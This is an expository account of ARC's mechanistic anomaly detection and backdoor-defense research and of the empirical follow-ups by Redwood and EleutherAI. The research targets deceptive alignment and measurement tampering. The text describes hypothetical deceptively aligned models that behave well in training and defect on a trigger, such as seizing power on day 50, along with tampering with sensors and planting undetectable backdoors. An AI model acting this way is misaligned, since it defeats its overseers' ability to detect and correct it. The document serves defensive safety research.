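The proof tracks the correlation $k$ between the network's internal values on two inputs. Each layer replaces $k$ with a power series in $k$ that has no negative coefficients. The constant term of the series is zero exactly when the average of $\sigma$ is zero, and in that case repeated layers move the correlation toward 0. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has a positive average. It moves the correlation toward 1, so a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.4$ from ReLU fixes this. The function tanh needs no correction because its average is already zero.

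Dunbar and Aaronson's proposed rare property is that no input from a given set makes all of the network's outputs negative. A network with $k$ nearly independent outputs makes them all negative with a probability of about $2^{-k}$ on any one input, so a large enough set should almost certainly contain such an input. They take no position on whether this version of the conjecture is true. Their theorem is useful either way, because anyone initializing a deep network can use it to see which activation functions keep different inputs apart. But it relies on an approximation that neglects small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

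Neither a proof nor a refutation of ARC's conjecture had turned up by December 2026.

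## 2022 and 2023: Anomaly detection as the first practical target

In November 2022, before ARC had a heuristic estimator, Christiano proposed using one for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags inputs on which a model produces its usual output for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents MAD as an approach to both ELK and deceptive alignment.

Xu explained the idea to Filan by comparing it with quality control. A manufacturer who can't say what a bad widget looks like can still measure every widget and set aside those far from the average. MAD applies this to a model's reasoning, because its output may look fine even when something is wrong. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gave a real example, in which OpenAI researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball and the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only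 appeared to be grasping the ball.

### Appearing on camera for the normal reason

In the vault example, MAD has four steps:

1. The owner collects trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.
2. The owner finds an explanation, $\pi$, of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in these cases.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, the owner checks whether $\pi$ still accounts for the prediction.
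4. If it does not, the owner flags the plan and rejects it.

The weights and the input determine the model's output, so it should be possible to explain its predictions from those alone. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, which is still there in the next frame. Christiano set aside explanations based on the model's history, such as that training fitted the model to reality, where diamonds stay where they are.

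If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation about stable atoms no longer applies, even if the fake is a perfect atom-for-atom copy. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. Christiano thought an action could plausibly be defined as "not stealing the diamond" if it left the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

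This is easier than full ELK because nobody has to find the model's concept of a diamond and translate it into human terms, or list the possible tricks in advance. Xu told Filan that the method would check only whether the model had stopped doing what it did in training, which was "maybe an easier thing to do, maybe not". But someone has to vouch for the trusted cases, because if tampering is common among them, it becomes part of the normal reason.

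The same test might catch a deceptively aligned model. Filan described a model that is trained on only the first 40 days, checks the date every day, and plans to seize power on day 50. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include that the date check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes and the explanation no longer holds, even if nobody knows what the model is about to do. The operators could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough if even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not judge the flagged case correctly.

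### The formal version

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues stated the method in terms of the estimator $G$. Let $M$ be the model, $D$ the trusted distribution of inputs, and $L(x,M(x))$ the loss, a number that is low when the model does well on input $x$. The first task is to find a set of arguments $\Pi$ that explains why the average loss is low, so that

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[L(x,M(x))]\mid\Pi\big)$$

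is low too. Then a new input $x^*$ arrives, and the model again has a low loss. The detector calculates

$$G\big(L(x^*,M(x^*))\mid\Pi\big).$$

If this estimate is also low, the old arguments explain the new success. If it is high, the model succeeded for some reason not included in $\Pi$, and the detector flags the input.

The loss can be found by running the model, but estimating it helps detect anomalies because the estimate uses only those features of the model's internal activity that explain its success on $D$. Neyman pointed out that if these features are enough to predict success on $x^*$, then the model is not behaving anomalously there. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives a version that uses high reward instead of low loss, and suggests learning the features by gradient descent while the model is training.

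A simpler method would look for unusual values anywhere in the network. Neyman objected that this gives every direction in the space of internal values the same weight, although some directions affect the model's behavior much more than others. He also objected that it works best when an anomaly shows up as a weighted sum of those values, while the feature that matters might be, say, the product of three of them. An unusual input is not necessarily an anomaly in ARC's sense. For example, a model is behaving normally when it uses the method it learned in training to add two numbers larger than any in its training data.

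### A worked example

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the method in a simple world. The game of life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space it reappears every four steps, one cell to the right and one cell down.

Imagine scientists who don't know the rules and can observe only two cells, through sensors A and B. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. B fires exactly 100 steps after A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent.

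The scientists train a model to reproduce these readings. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells live, and then runs the rules. A heuristic argument that treats all cells as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument starts from the chance that a glider appears at random, about 0.004% per cell. The glider's path is probably clear, and a glider that crosses A will reach B 100 steps later. This argument predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is still too low but 40 times the first estimate.

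To find out whether a glider caused a new instance of the pattern, the scientists check whether the events in the argument happened. If the five cells appeared and nothing got in the way, a glider caused the pattern; otherwise, it came from coincidence or some other mechanism. People can do this by hand for five cells, but ARC wanted a test that a computer could apply to explanations of models with trillions of parameters.

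### Keeping false alarms down

A complete explanation of the training data will also include some rare reasons. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the remaining 0.01%. Under an explanation that includes both, a new acorn would count as normal. In the vault, the model might likewise assign tampering a tiny probability on the trusted cases, so the complete explanation would include tampering.

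ARC's proposed solution was to choose a small number $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of the behavior that bad reasons could account for in training. In the simplest case there are $N$ separate reasons with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k.$$

The detector flags a new input if any plausibly good set fails to explain it. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, gliders alone form such a set, so the detector flags an acorn. Explanations of real networks would not come as a list of separate reasons, so ARC proposed using sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in $\pi$ and ignore others.

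This rule is conservative, so it can produce false alarms. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, but the diamond appears stable for a billion different reasons, all equally common. The detector can drop any one of them, so it will flag an ordinary case. Christiano thought these errors were mild. Cleaner training data would allow a smaller $\varepsilon$, or the AI could propose plans that rely on the usual reasons in closer to the usual proportions.

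The detector would raise far more false alarms if it could divide an argument in any way. Every new input has some property $X$ that is rare in the training data, such as a particular combination of live cells. The detector could split the glider argument into one part for cases with $X$ and another for cases without it. The part without $X$ would explain almost all the training data but not the new input, so the detector would flag every new input. ARC hoped to prevent this by starting from a single argument and allowing the detector only to remove parts of it. If $X$ does not appear in the original argument, there should be no "without $X$" part to keep. Whether this would work depended on what form heuristic arguments took.

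### Safe for any reason

An anomaly detector does not solve ELK by itself, because it may also flag harmless but unfamiliar events, such as a new defense against a new kind of robber. Xu told Filan that ARC wanted the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but would accept any reason for it being in the vault.

ARC proposed using two sensors. Suppose a scale weighs the diamond while a camera films it. In training the two readings agree because a real diamond causes both. Then a robber arrives, and the AI can pull any of five levers at a cost of \$1 each. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register one. Tampering costs \$2 and the wall costs \$3, so a search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors indicate a diamond will choose tampering.

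The detector looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for nearly all the agreement between the sensors in training, and for each sensor's reading on the new input, but not for the two readings occurring together. If the AI builds the wall, no such sub-explanation exists, because explaining the individual readings requires the fact that the wall kept the diamond in place, and explaining the training data requires the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors. Together, these facts explain why both readings occur at once. If the AI tampers, the sub-explanation can include the assumption that the two sensors never malfunction at once, since they hardly ever did in training.

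The detector would then have an account in which the camera shows a diamond and the scale registers one, but the two do not happen together. Xu agreed that this sounds absurd. No ordinary probability distribution allows it, which is one reason ARC did not want its estimator to use such a distribution. By late 2022 ARC had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

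### What had to go right

In the comments on ARC's proposal, Christiano listed problems that might have no solution. ARC needed to define a suitable notion of explanation, test whether an explanation applies to a particular input, limit the number of sub-explanations to avoid false alarms, and find explanations of important behaviors efficiently. If the approach failed, he thought the most likely reason would be that ARC could not define an explanation or could not find the ones it needed.

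ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk. An explanation might need as many parameters as the model, or 175 billion for GPT-3. No person could read it or would need to, and a computer might learn it alongside the model. Explanations can also be larger than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life fit into about 200 bits, while explaining some correlation might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. But a pattern that produces a large correlation must appear fairly often when the model runs, so a search using about as much computation should find it. Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation is never much harder than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

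The plan also rested on what Christiano called a "fuzzier philosophical claim": if every small heuristic argument that explains the training behavior also applies to a new input, the model does not know anything strange is happening. Ramana Kumar objected that this was unfalsifiable, since it seemed simply to define what the model knows. Christiano replied that people could look for cases in which a model clearly knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them, and could also test a detector, once one existed, on real examples of tampering.

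Kumar also worried that an explanation of the network's circuits might have little to do with real diamonds. On the training data, the circuits might do something that resembles tracking an object, and they might keep doing it after a robber has taken the diamond. Christiano answered that the detector needs only one explanation that covers the training data but not the theft, and he tentatively believed one would always exist. But without a definition of "explanation", neither could properly test a proposed counterexample.

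Vikrant Varma raised the case of a deceptive model that considers betrayal on every input and decides against it during training. Its scheming would then be part of the normal explanation. Christiano answered that a sub-explanation could replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth". The sub-explanation would account for the training behavior equally well and would fail as soon as the model lied.

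### Whether two mechanisms can be told apart

There may be no fast way to tell which of two clearly different mechanisms produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat primality test. To test whether $n$ is prime, one picks a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for most choices of $a$, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

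The smallest Carmichael number is $561=3\times 11\times 17$. It passes the Fermat test because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all divide 560. A prime passes more simply, because its only prime factor is itself. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and used it to search for a prime with some additional rare property could find a Carmichael number instead, if the property is much more common among other numbers than among primes. Likewise, a model might predict smiling faces both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the cameras, and have nothing inside it that distinguishes the two cases.

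Mathematicians have better tests, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which also examines smaller powers of $a$. With $n=561$ and $a=2$, the remainder of $2^{280}$ is 1 and the remainder of $2^{140}$ is 67, so squaring 67 gives a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and $-1$ could do that, so 561 is not prime. But Christiano saw no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. Gradient descent might similarly find a predictor without finding the test that separates its mechanisms.

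Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart, but he was not very reassured by this. A rule that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently would have to cover every possible circuit, which would be a remarkable discovery, and it was hard to recognize a counterexample without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of the rule is true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering.

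If there is no such rule, MAD cannot work on its own, and other approaches face the same difficulty. If no efficient procedure can recognize tampering, training cannot produce a truthful reporter, and understanding the network's internals would not provide such a procedure. Developers would need something else, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do. Christiano disliked relying on this, because the most capable systems might still "want" to tamper, with only the defenders' physical advantage stopping them.

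### The value of partial success

Christiano argued that the plan would be worthwhile even if no method could find explanations for every model, because ARC might still produce algorithms that work in practice or a precise goal against which interpretability researchers could measure progress. He also considered the objection that ARC was only moving the hard part of alignment into the search for explanations. He replied that a well-defined search problem, even an intractable one, is an improvement on a problem that nobody can state. That defense depends on ARC first defining what counts as an explanation.

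Xu described to Filan a more limited version of MAD, for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The operators record every mechanism that appears in, say, a million clean samples and treat any new mechanism as an anomaly. They inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to the approved list. This could catch a model that acts against its operators at random once in a trillion inputs. Xu expected a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but a model with thousands of them could produce thousands of times as many false alarms.

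Xu thought this version would help with at least some deceptive alignment but would not be very useful for ELK, where the AI may need to do things it has never done before. Xu also doubted that ARC would end up with only the limited version, because the most likely outcome was "that we just get nothing", and if ARC got anything, it would probably get both versions. Xu estimated a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years. On this view, most of MAD's value depended on complete success, and it was unlikely to yield a useful tool if the larger plan failed.

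### What ARC had built by 2023

At the time, ARC was dividing its research about equally among defining heuristic arguments, finding them, and using them to detect anomalies. Its detection work concentrated on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model. This work covered only models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training set.

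By July 2023, according to Xu, ARC had a clearer idea of how anomaly detection should work and which mechanisms would be hardest to tell apart. It had also formally stated what a good estimator should do for a restricted class of circuits, and it had a variant of cumulant propagation, called reductant propagation, that was more accurate on most of the circuits it had tried. ARC staff wrote code to check their estimators, though Xu hesitated to call this experimental work. ARC still had no general method for finding an explanation of a trained network, so it could not run the full detector on one.

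Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, was meanwhile building test problems for telling mechanisms apart. Xu warned Filan that progress would be hard to measure because simple methods, such as fine-tuning the model, already did well on the available tests. Xu doubted that these methods would work in more complicated settings.

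## 2023 to 2025: Anomaly detection tried without formal explanations

Other researchers worked on the problem ARC had posed but described normal behavior with ordinary statistics instead of heuristic arguments. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and collaborators recommended such experiments as a complement to ARC's theory, because the experiments don't require a principled definition of a "reason". Most of these detectors record a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while producing an output) on trusted inputs, then flag later inputs that produce unusual activations.

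### Redwood's tampering benchmarks

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) released the test problems that Redwood Research had been building. In these problems, an AI makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to confirm. The release turned ARC's puzzle of the camera and the scale into four datasets on which people can train real models.

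In one dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a vault holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber take turns acting on it. Three print statements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. An example is a real positive if all three checks pass and the diamond is still there.

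A detector gets 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. It does not train on the true answers for the untrusted programs. Its score is the AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The other datasets contain questions about whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target or only fool the auditor, whether a passage of text meets a certain condition, and whether a function that passes its tests is correct.

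Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements. A simple baseline uses only this model's output, in the hope that it is less confident about fake positives. Most of the other techniques train a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's activations. One probe is trained to detect untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, since these may be failed attempts at tampering and successful tampering might leave similar traces. Another is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will differ most from the trusted ones.

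On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that all four did. On the stories, the probe for contradictory measurements did best but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it detected a real difference but got its direction wrong. The probe for contradictory measurements also helped on the text task. On the functions, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

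The text and function datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, so the failure on functions may be due to an unrealistic test. Roger and colleagues still expected their techniques to fail seriously in some important cases. They also used the true labels to choose which techniques to feature, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on a new problem.

### A detector in full

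EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built a different test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. This produced 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of twelve datasets and eight base models.

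The detector learns from Alice's easy questions alone and must then tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the trusted questions and record a list of internal numbers, $x$, for each one. Mallen and colleagues used the outputs of probes at every layer; later versions use the activations themselves.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists.
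3. For a new question, calculate the Mahalanobis distance
$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$
4. Flag the question if $d(x)$ is above some threshold.

Suppose there are only two internal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. A new input gives $(2,2)$. Both numbers are high, but they are high together, and

$$d^2=\frac{2^2-2(0.8)(2)(2)+2^2}{1-0.8^2}=\frac{1.6}{0.36}\approx 4.4,$$

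so the distance is about 2.1. Another input gives $(1,-1)$. Neither number is unusual on its own, but they have moved in opposite directions, and the same formula gives $d^2=3.6/0.36=10$, a distance of about 3.2. The detector therefore treats $(1,-1)$ as stranger than $(2,2)$, although it is only half as far from the mean in the ordinary sense.

Mallen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95. Whether that is good enough depends on what the detector is for. If the distances for normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal inputs would catch about half of the anomalies. That might be fine for a batch of exam questions. But if only one input in a million were anomalous, operators would get about 20,000 false alarms for every anomaly they caught.

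Neyman's objection to such methods also applies here, because the distance ignores how much an unusual combination of numbers affects the model's answer.

### Harder names and a second model

In the original test, a detector could do well just by noticing that the prompt did not contain "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used names that the detector had not seen. This made most of the tasks harder. The paper tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives the average AUROC of its detectors on each task.

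| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| City hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic for both models. On Llama, they did no better than guessing on the other tasks, but not all of those failures are evidence against the detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's mistakes for hemispheres, implication or science, so there was little to detect. In the science questions, nearly all the trusted answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers were "false", a much larger shift than intended.

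The populations and sentiment tasks are more worrying because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob, and the detectors still missed it. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall spread. More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. The team tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of mostly inactive features. Counting features never active on trusted data gave almost the same scores as the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

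The team also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone replaced part of its internal activity. This comes closer to ARC's idea of a mechanism because it accounts for what the activity does. On one task, detecting Bob's answers about implication, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 on Mistral's activations and 0.91 on attribution scores, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*. But EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that look only at activations.

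Using a model's internals worked better than using its outputs alone, but the evidence is limited. Johnston and colleagues' nearest equivalent to an output-only detector rephrases the question, suggests that one answer is "no" and measures how far the model's answer moves. It scored 0.51 on Mistral, against 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. A better output-only method might narrow the gap. On Redwood's function task, the closest of the four to everyday programming work, using the internals did not help.

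Bob's method sometimes gives the right answer, so the test includes the case ARC wanted to detect, a normal output produced in an abnormal way. On questions where Bob's method was right, the activation detector scored 0.83 on Mistral, slightly better than on those where Alice and Bob disagreed. This is encouraging, but the detector may have recognized a Bob-like character rather than a faulty method. That explanation is more plausible because the detectors also scored well on modular addition, where Mistral hardly learned Bob's mistakes.

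Scores rose when the detector could use the unlabeled test questions as a batch. The best such method reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It suits someone who can collect failures and improve the detector over time, but not someone who has to catch the first failure.

None of these tests used a model trained to evade detection, and detectors that read activations can fail against such a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, aims to avoid this weakness. Its method estimates how far a small set of trusted examples can account for the model's output on a new input. It samples different settings of the model's weights, measures how closely the behavior on the new input is tied to the behavior on the trusted examples, and flags the input if the tie is weak. It achieved an average defense rating of 0.93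 on a standard set of backdoored image models covering seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also outperformed earlier detectors on language models, including some deliberately obfuscated models. This method is closer in spirit to ARC's proposal, but its explanation consists of examples rather than an argument about how the network works.

### Writing an estimator that runs

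ARC's version of MAD needs an estimator that works on a single input as well as on averages. Covariance propagation handles averages, and an extra rule extends it to one input. When a network multiplies two internal values $a$ and $b$ with averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the product is exactly

$$ab=\mu_a\mu_b+\mu_a(b-\mu_b)+\mu_b(a-\mu_a)+(a-\mu_a)(b-\mu_b).$$

The estimator keeps the last term only if its argument includes a relation between $a$ and $b$. Suppose both averages are 1 and a new input makes both values 3. The true product is 9, but without the last term the estimate is $1+2+2=5$. The missing 4 comes from the two values rising together, which the argument does not account for. If the model's success depends on that 4, the detector should flag the input.

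A simple estimator for a neural network can describe the activations at each layer with a normal distribution. It computes how the next layer changes this distribution, fits a new normal distribution to the result, and repeats this until it reaches the output. Wu (2025) developed a family of methods that work this way, called deduction-projection estimators, to estimate how a model behaves over a whole input distribution without running it on samples.

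A normal distribution can also score a single input by how improbable its activations are. The negative logarithm of the distribution's density is $d(x)^2/2$ plus a constant, so this score is the Mahalanobis detector again. ARC's estimator would deduce $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the weights, whereas EleutherAI measured them by running the model.

An estimator that works layer by layer can miss that two results came from the same calculation. Consider a network whose first layer calculates a complicated function $h(x)$ and whose second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results match. The output is always 1, but a layer-by-layer estimator that cannot analyze $h$ might put the chance of a match at 50%. Measuring the output directly avoids this mistake, but separate measurements at each layer don't explain how the activations lead to the output.

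Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, is another way to build an estimator. An argument lists the paths through the network that matter, and the estimator feeds unrelated inputs into all the others. If the altered network fails on a new input where the original succeeds, the original must have used a path outside the argument. This method needs far more computation than deducing averages, and it can miss anomalies when the argument omits relevant components. Suppose one component is enough to explain the model's success, but in the full network a second component cancels its effect and a third makes up for the loss. An argument that lists only the first component looks complete. If the model then succeeds on a strange input through a fourth component instead of the third, the detector will miss the anomaly.

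### Support for the problem and for the theory

Redwood and EleutherAI could work on anomaly detection without accepting or using ARC's account of explanations. They produced public datasets, code and scores that others can try to beat. This is good evidence that the problem is worth posing on its own, but the evidence that the work has produced a dependable tool is weaker. Johnston and colleagues thought the methods might serve in low-stakes applications but would need better detectors and tests for high-stakes ones, and EleutherAI gave mechanistic anomaly detection lower priority after the Llama results.

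These scores provide little evidence for or against ARC's theory, because none of the detectors used a heuristic argument. The failures on Llama are evidence against the assumption that an unusual mechanism will produce outlying activations. Redwood's probe for contradictory measurements provides the most direct support for ARC's thinking. Christiano helped devise it, and it relies on ARC's idea that several sensors reveal more than a single sensor does, but it doesn't need a formal definition of an explanation.

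The tests also left out much of what worried ARC, since the anomalies were common, deliberately planted, and triggered by a simple cue in the prompt. A detector built on heuristic arguments would at least have to beat the Mahalanobis distance on these easier problems before anyone could credit the theory with better detection.

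## 2024: Backdoor defense as a formal stand-in for deception

A model with a backdoor misbehaves on inputs that contain an attacker's secret trigger and behaves normally on almost all others. A deceptively aligned model is similar, except that its triggers are inputs that lead it to defect, rather than ones an attacker chose. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) formalized this comparison as a game and proved when a defender can win it.

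Earlier work had ruled out the most obvious defense, inspecting the model for a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used digital signatures, the cryptography that authenticates documents, to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection can find. For one kind of training algorithm, the backdoor is undetectable even if the defender can read every weight. Anyone with the secret key can set off the backdoor by slightly altering any input.

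ARC gave the defender the easier task of deciding, while the model is in use, whether a given input is the trigger. An operator who can do this can block the input without first determining whether the model has a backdoor. The 2022 paper contained a run-time defense that averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, but it works only for models that satisfy a smoothness assumption. ARC wanted a theory without that assumption.

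### The rules of the game

The functions in the game take $n$ bits as input and return 0 or 1. They all belong to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as the circuits below a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ such that
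$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must accept the clean pair or reject the backdoored one.

The defender gets a complete description of one function and can test it on random inputs from $D$, but never sees the other function. If $f^*$ breaks the conditions in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin selects $f^*$. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. The trigger is rare because the inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, including $x^*$, have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

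The attacker cannot choose the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. An attacker who knew $x^*$ from the start could let $f$ return 1 only on $x^*$ and let $f^*$ return 1 only on some other random input. This would in effect remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whatever the result of the coin flip, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated input, so no defender could do better than guess.

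### Defense without limits on computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $\mathcal{F}$. This is the size $d$ of the largest set of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. It also governs how many random examples a learner needs, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

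$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the best confidence between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$ when these exceed one half. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. Near-certain defense requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $1/d$.

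The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way, gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original function labels the rare inputs at random. If the trigger is one of these, the attacker flips only its label. A random labeling with one label flipped is still random, so on rare inputs the defender can only guess.

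The defender tries to infer the value of $f$ on the given input. The defender collects about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random examples of the given function's behavior, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the value on the input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the given function's output.

A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, and the new function could then reproduce the backdoor. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, at most a fifth of the repetitions include such an input on average, so the majority vote can outweigh them. The learning algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, has an error rate of at most about $5d\varepsilon$, which is small when $\varepsilon$ is small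 compared with $1/d$. Hanneke and colleagues used the same voting scheme in 2022 against attackers who corrupt part of a training set, and ARC adapted their proof to an attacker who can rewrite the function itself.

Retraining is not the only way to smooth out a backdoor. Let $|h-f'|$ be the probability that a function $h$ disagrees with the given function $f'$ on a random input. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues analyze a defender who draws one function $h$ at random, with probability proportional to

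$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $P$ is a suitable starting distribution and $m$ controls how closely $h$ has to match $f'$. The defender rejects if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the given input. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of drawing any particular $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, so the backdoor has little influence on the result. The guarantee is weaker than for voting by only a logarithmic factor. ARC thought this approach more promising for real networks, because one could approximate it by randomly perturbing the existing weights instead of training from scratch.

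### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 learning algorithm takes exponential time. ARC therefore defined a class as efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any confidence $1-\delta$ in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, provided $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Without that condition on $\varepsilon$, even a defender with unlimited computation would usually fail.

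Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to approximate any function in the class, under any distribution, to any desired accuracy and confidence. Replacing the slow algorithm in the voting defense with such an algorithm makes the defense run in polynomial time.

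The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a random oracle, an imaginary source of perfectly random answers. The counterexample is a set of $2^n$ functions whose values come from separate calls to the oracle. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose and the defender can accept everything without having to detect a backdoor. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which each function has one input with a specially assigned value. The attacker then has a valid choice, but the defender can read the exception in the function's description. They conjecture that a similar example exists without the oracle, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse.

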